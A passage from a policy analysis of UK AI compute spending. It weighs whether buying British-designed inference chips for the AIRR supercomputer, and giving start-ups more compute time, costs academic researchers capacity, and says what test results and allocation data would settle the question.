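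When Kendall launched the plan, she repeated her claim that five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, City AM's *Liz Kendall hails ‘Brit-maxxing’ as Labour bets £1.1bn on AI chip race* reported. That figure measures who controls the computers, not who designs the chips, so putting a British chip in a British public machine would hardly change it.

Saving electricity is a stronger argument for buying the chips. Lumai's *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) welcomed the commitment and linked it to the difficulty of finding enough power for data centres. Lumai has an obvious interest, but the AIRR machine does have this problem. DSIT plans for a maximum of 30 megawatts, so chips that did twice as much work per watt could greatly increase what the machine can do without a larger grid connection.

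The Next Web linked the purchases to ministers' wish to stop British chip companies leaving for the United States. A government order may encourage a company to stay, but only a condition in the contract could require it to, and no such condition is public. The contracts are also not a cheap way to create jobs. At £146.8m for 450 jobs, each job would cost about £326,000, although the government should also get useful hardware for its money.

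Ministers have been inconsistent about whether the chips must be British. Kendall offered the original £100m to British start-ups. In its June press release, the government said the £150m was for "innovative startups and British firms". But in a written answer published on the same day as the plan, it said procurement depended on value for money, security and performance "rather than the nationality of suppliers" (UK Parliament, 2026). Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* pointed out that the plan does not require the government to buy from companies based in Britain, and that foreign owners control several prominent British semiconductor firms.

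All three companies chosen so far are British. Whether foreign companies can compete matters more for the next £250m, which the government has described only as a purchase of specialised hardware. If they can compete on equal terms, the money is for new technology, and British firms will win only if they are good enough. Otherwise, it is a subsidy for British industry out of a research budget.

### What researchers could lose

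The government is giving up reliable computing power to buy untried chips that could fail. At the price it paid for Zenith, £146.8m would buy about 24 AI exaflops from AMD, more than the whole AIRR had in 2025. The risk would be justified if the new chips ran most models well, but researchers would be worse off with chips that ran only a few.

The government has limited this risk. The first inference chips account for a fifth of the machine's budget, and DSIT has kept £350m for established hardware and the data centre. It is also buying in two stages, so it could use the results from 2028 to decide how to spend the £250m. It won't have long to decide, though, because the complete machine is due by March 2030 and the chips will take time to make.

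Software may be a bigger problem than the chips. Most AI researchers use programs that others have spent years adapting to Nvidia's hardware. Even on a machine supplied by AMD, a large and experienced company, one common training tool did not work at first. The new machine could include three British systems as well as the established chips, each with its own software, and a research group with one programmer won't want to learn them all.

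For inference, researchers might not have to adapt models to the chips themselves. Many people use the same few open models, which anyone can download and run. A supplier could adapt those models to its chips and let researchers query them over a network, so most users wouldn't need to know which chip produced the answer. This would work well for someone who wants to put a million questions to a standard model, but less well for someone whose new kind of model no supplier has adapted.

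Researchers would also be helping companies test their products. Scientists have always done some of this, for example on Dawn, but earlier buyers accepted faults in new hardware to get a better computer. The government now counts the testing itself as a benefit.

The Scaling Inference Lab could protect researchers from the worst of this, because engineers could find many faults there first. The government has not said that chips must pass through the lab before they enter the AIRR. Such a rule would cost little money, though it would take the companies some time.

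People who train models have the most to lose, because a chip designed only for inference generally cannot do their work. A rough estimate shows how much this matters. If the data centre takes £100m of the £350m, the government will have £250m for established chips. Starting from Zenith's price and assuming that value for money improves by 30 to 50 per cent a year until 2029, that would buy about 90 to 135 AI exaflops. With Isambard-AI, Zenith and the planned cloud service, the AIRR would have:

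42 + 90 to 135 = about 130 to 180 AI exaflops suitable for training.

That is six to nine times the 2025 capacity, rather than twenty times. It would still be a large improvement, and DSIT had always intended the AIRR to do both kinds of work. The AI Security Institute, which tests models mainly by running them, could benefit a lot from more inference capacity, as could scientists who use AI agents. But a group training a model to read medical scans will gain much less capacity than the headline figure implies.

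### Who gets the computing time

The government could buy British chips and still give all the time on them to universities. In its July notice, DSIT kept control of the new machine's access policy, so the suppliers will not decide who uses their hardware. Ministers have separately given start-ups a larger share of the AIRR, which affects researchers now, while the new machine is years away.

Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications in three months, for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The AIRR's first two machines could supply at most:

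6,472 chips × 8,760 hours in a year = about 57 million GPU-hours.

Start-ups therefore asked for more time in one quarter than the two machines together could provide to all users in a year. The average request was about 335,000 hours, more than twice the 150,000-hour awards that the AIRR has offered other users. At the assumed price of £2 an hour, the requests together would be worth about £134m.

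The 67 million hours requested overstate what the companies need. The time is free, so applicants have little reason to ask for less, and some of them probably wanted to spread it over more than a year. A fairer measure would be how much they would rent at a subsidised price. Even so, the fund cannot come close to meeting the demand, and most applicants will get nothing. By the end of July, the fund had backed 11 start-ups with investment, computing time or both.

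In June the fund doubled the computing time available to the companies it supports, but gave no figure for the allocation before or after. The roadmap guaranteed shares to both Sovereign AI and the AI Security Institute without giving percentages, and the government does not seem to have published any since. Salmon's count of university projects does not show how the hours were divided.

The effect on other users depends on that missing figure. If the fund had 5 per cent of the time, doubling its share to 10 per cent would take away about a twentieth of everyone else's time. If it started with 20 per cent, everyone else would lose a quarter. Zenith opened soon afterwards and may have made up for part of the loss, but the government also seems to have taken Dawn out of the AIRR.

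The start-ups don't pay cash for their computing time, but they may give the government a chance to invest in them. The Next Web reports that when six companies received access to the supercomputers, the government kept a right of first refusal on future investments, which normally means the first chance to invest when a company raises more money. Computing time has become one way for the state to find and secure investments. University researchers offer no such return, and a fund looking for another company like Fractile would choose projects by different standards from a research council.

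The AIRR's published aim was to relieve a shortage that was holding back research, but ministers can reasonably say that companies were always among its intended users. DSIT wrote in 2025 that the machines would serve start-ups as well as researchers. A company that develops a useful drug with public compute may do more good than another academic paper.

### What would settle the question

Helping chip companies is already one of the purposes of public compute. The government says so in its documents and has signed contracts on that basis. It is still uncertain whether research suffers as a result, and finding out depends largely on information that the government has or soon will have.

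Test results would be the most useful. Once the first chips are running, the department could time them on programs from UKRI's test library and compare them with the AMD or Nvidia hardware the same money would have bought. The comparison should include electricity and the staff time needed to adapt programs. It should also cover programs that researchers already use, because suppliers could tune their chips to a short list of tests. If the British hardware does as well or better, researchers will have lost nothing from the purchase.

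The department could also publish how many hours universities, companies, the AI Security Institute and other public bodies receive each year. A steady share for universities would support ministers' claim that the AIRR is still mainly a research service. If that share falls while start-ups' share grows, then whoever makes the chips, the AIRR will have become more of an industrial subsidy.

How the government spends the £250m for the second phase will be the clearest sign of its priorities. Officials could wait for results from the first chips, ask researchers which ones they want more of and let foreign suppliers compete. If they instead promise the money to British companies before anyone has used the first chips, they will be putting the suppliers' needs ahead of the researchers'.
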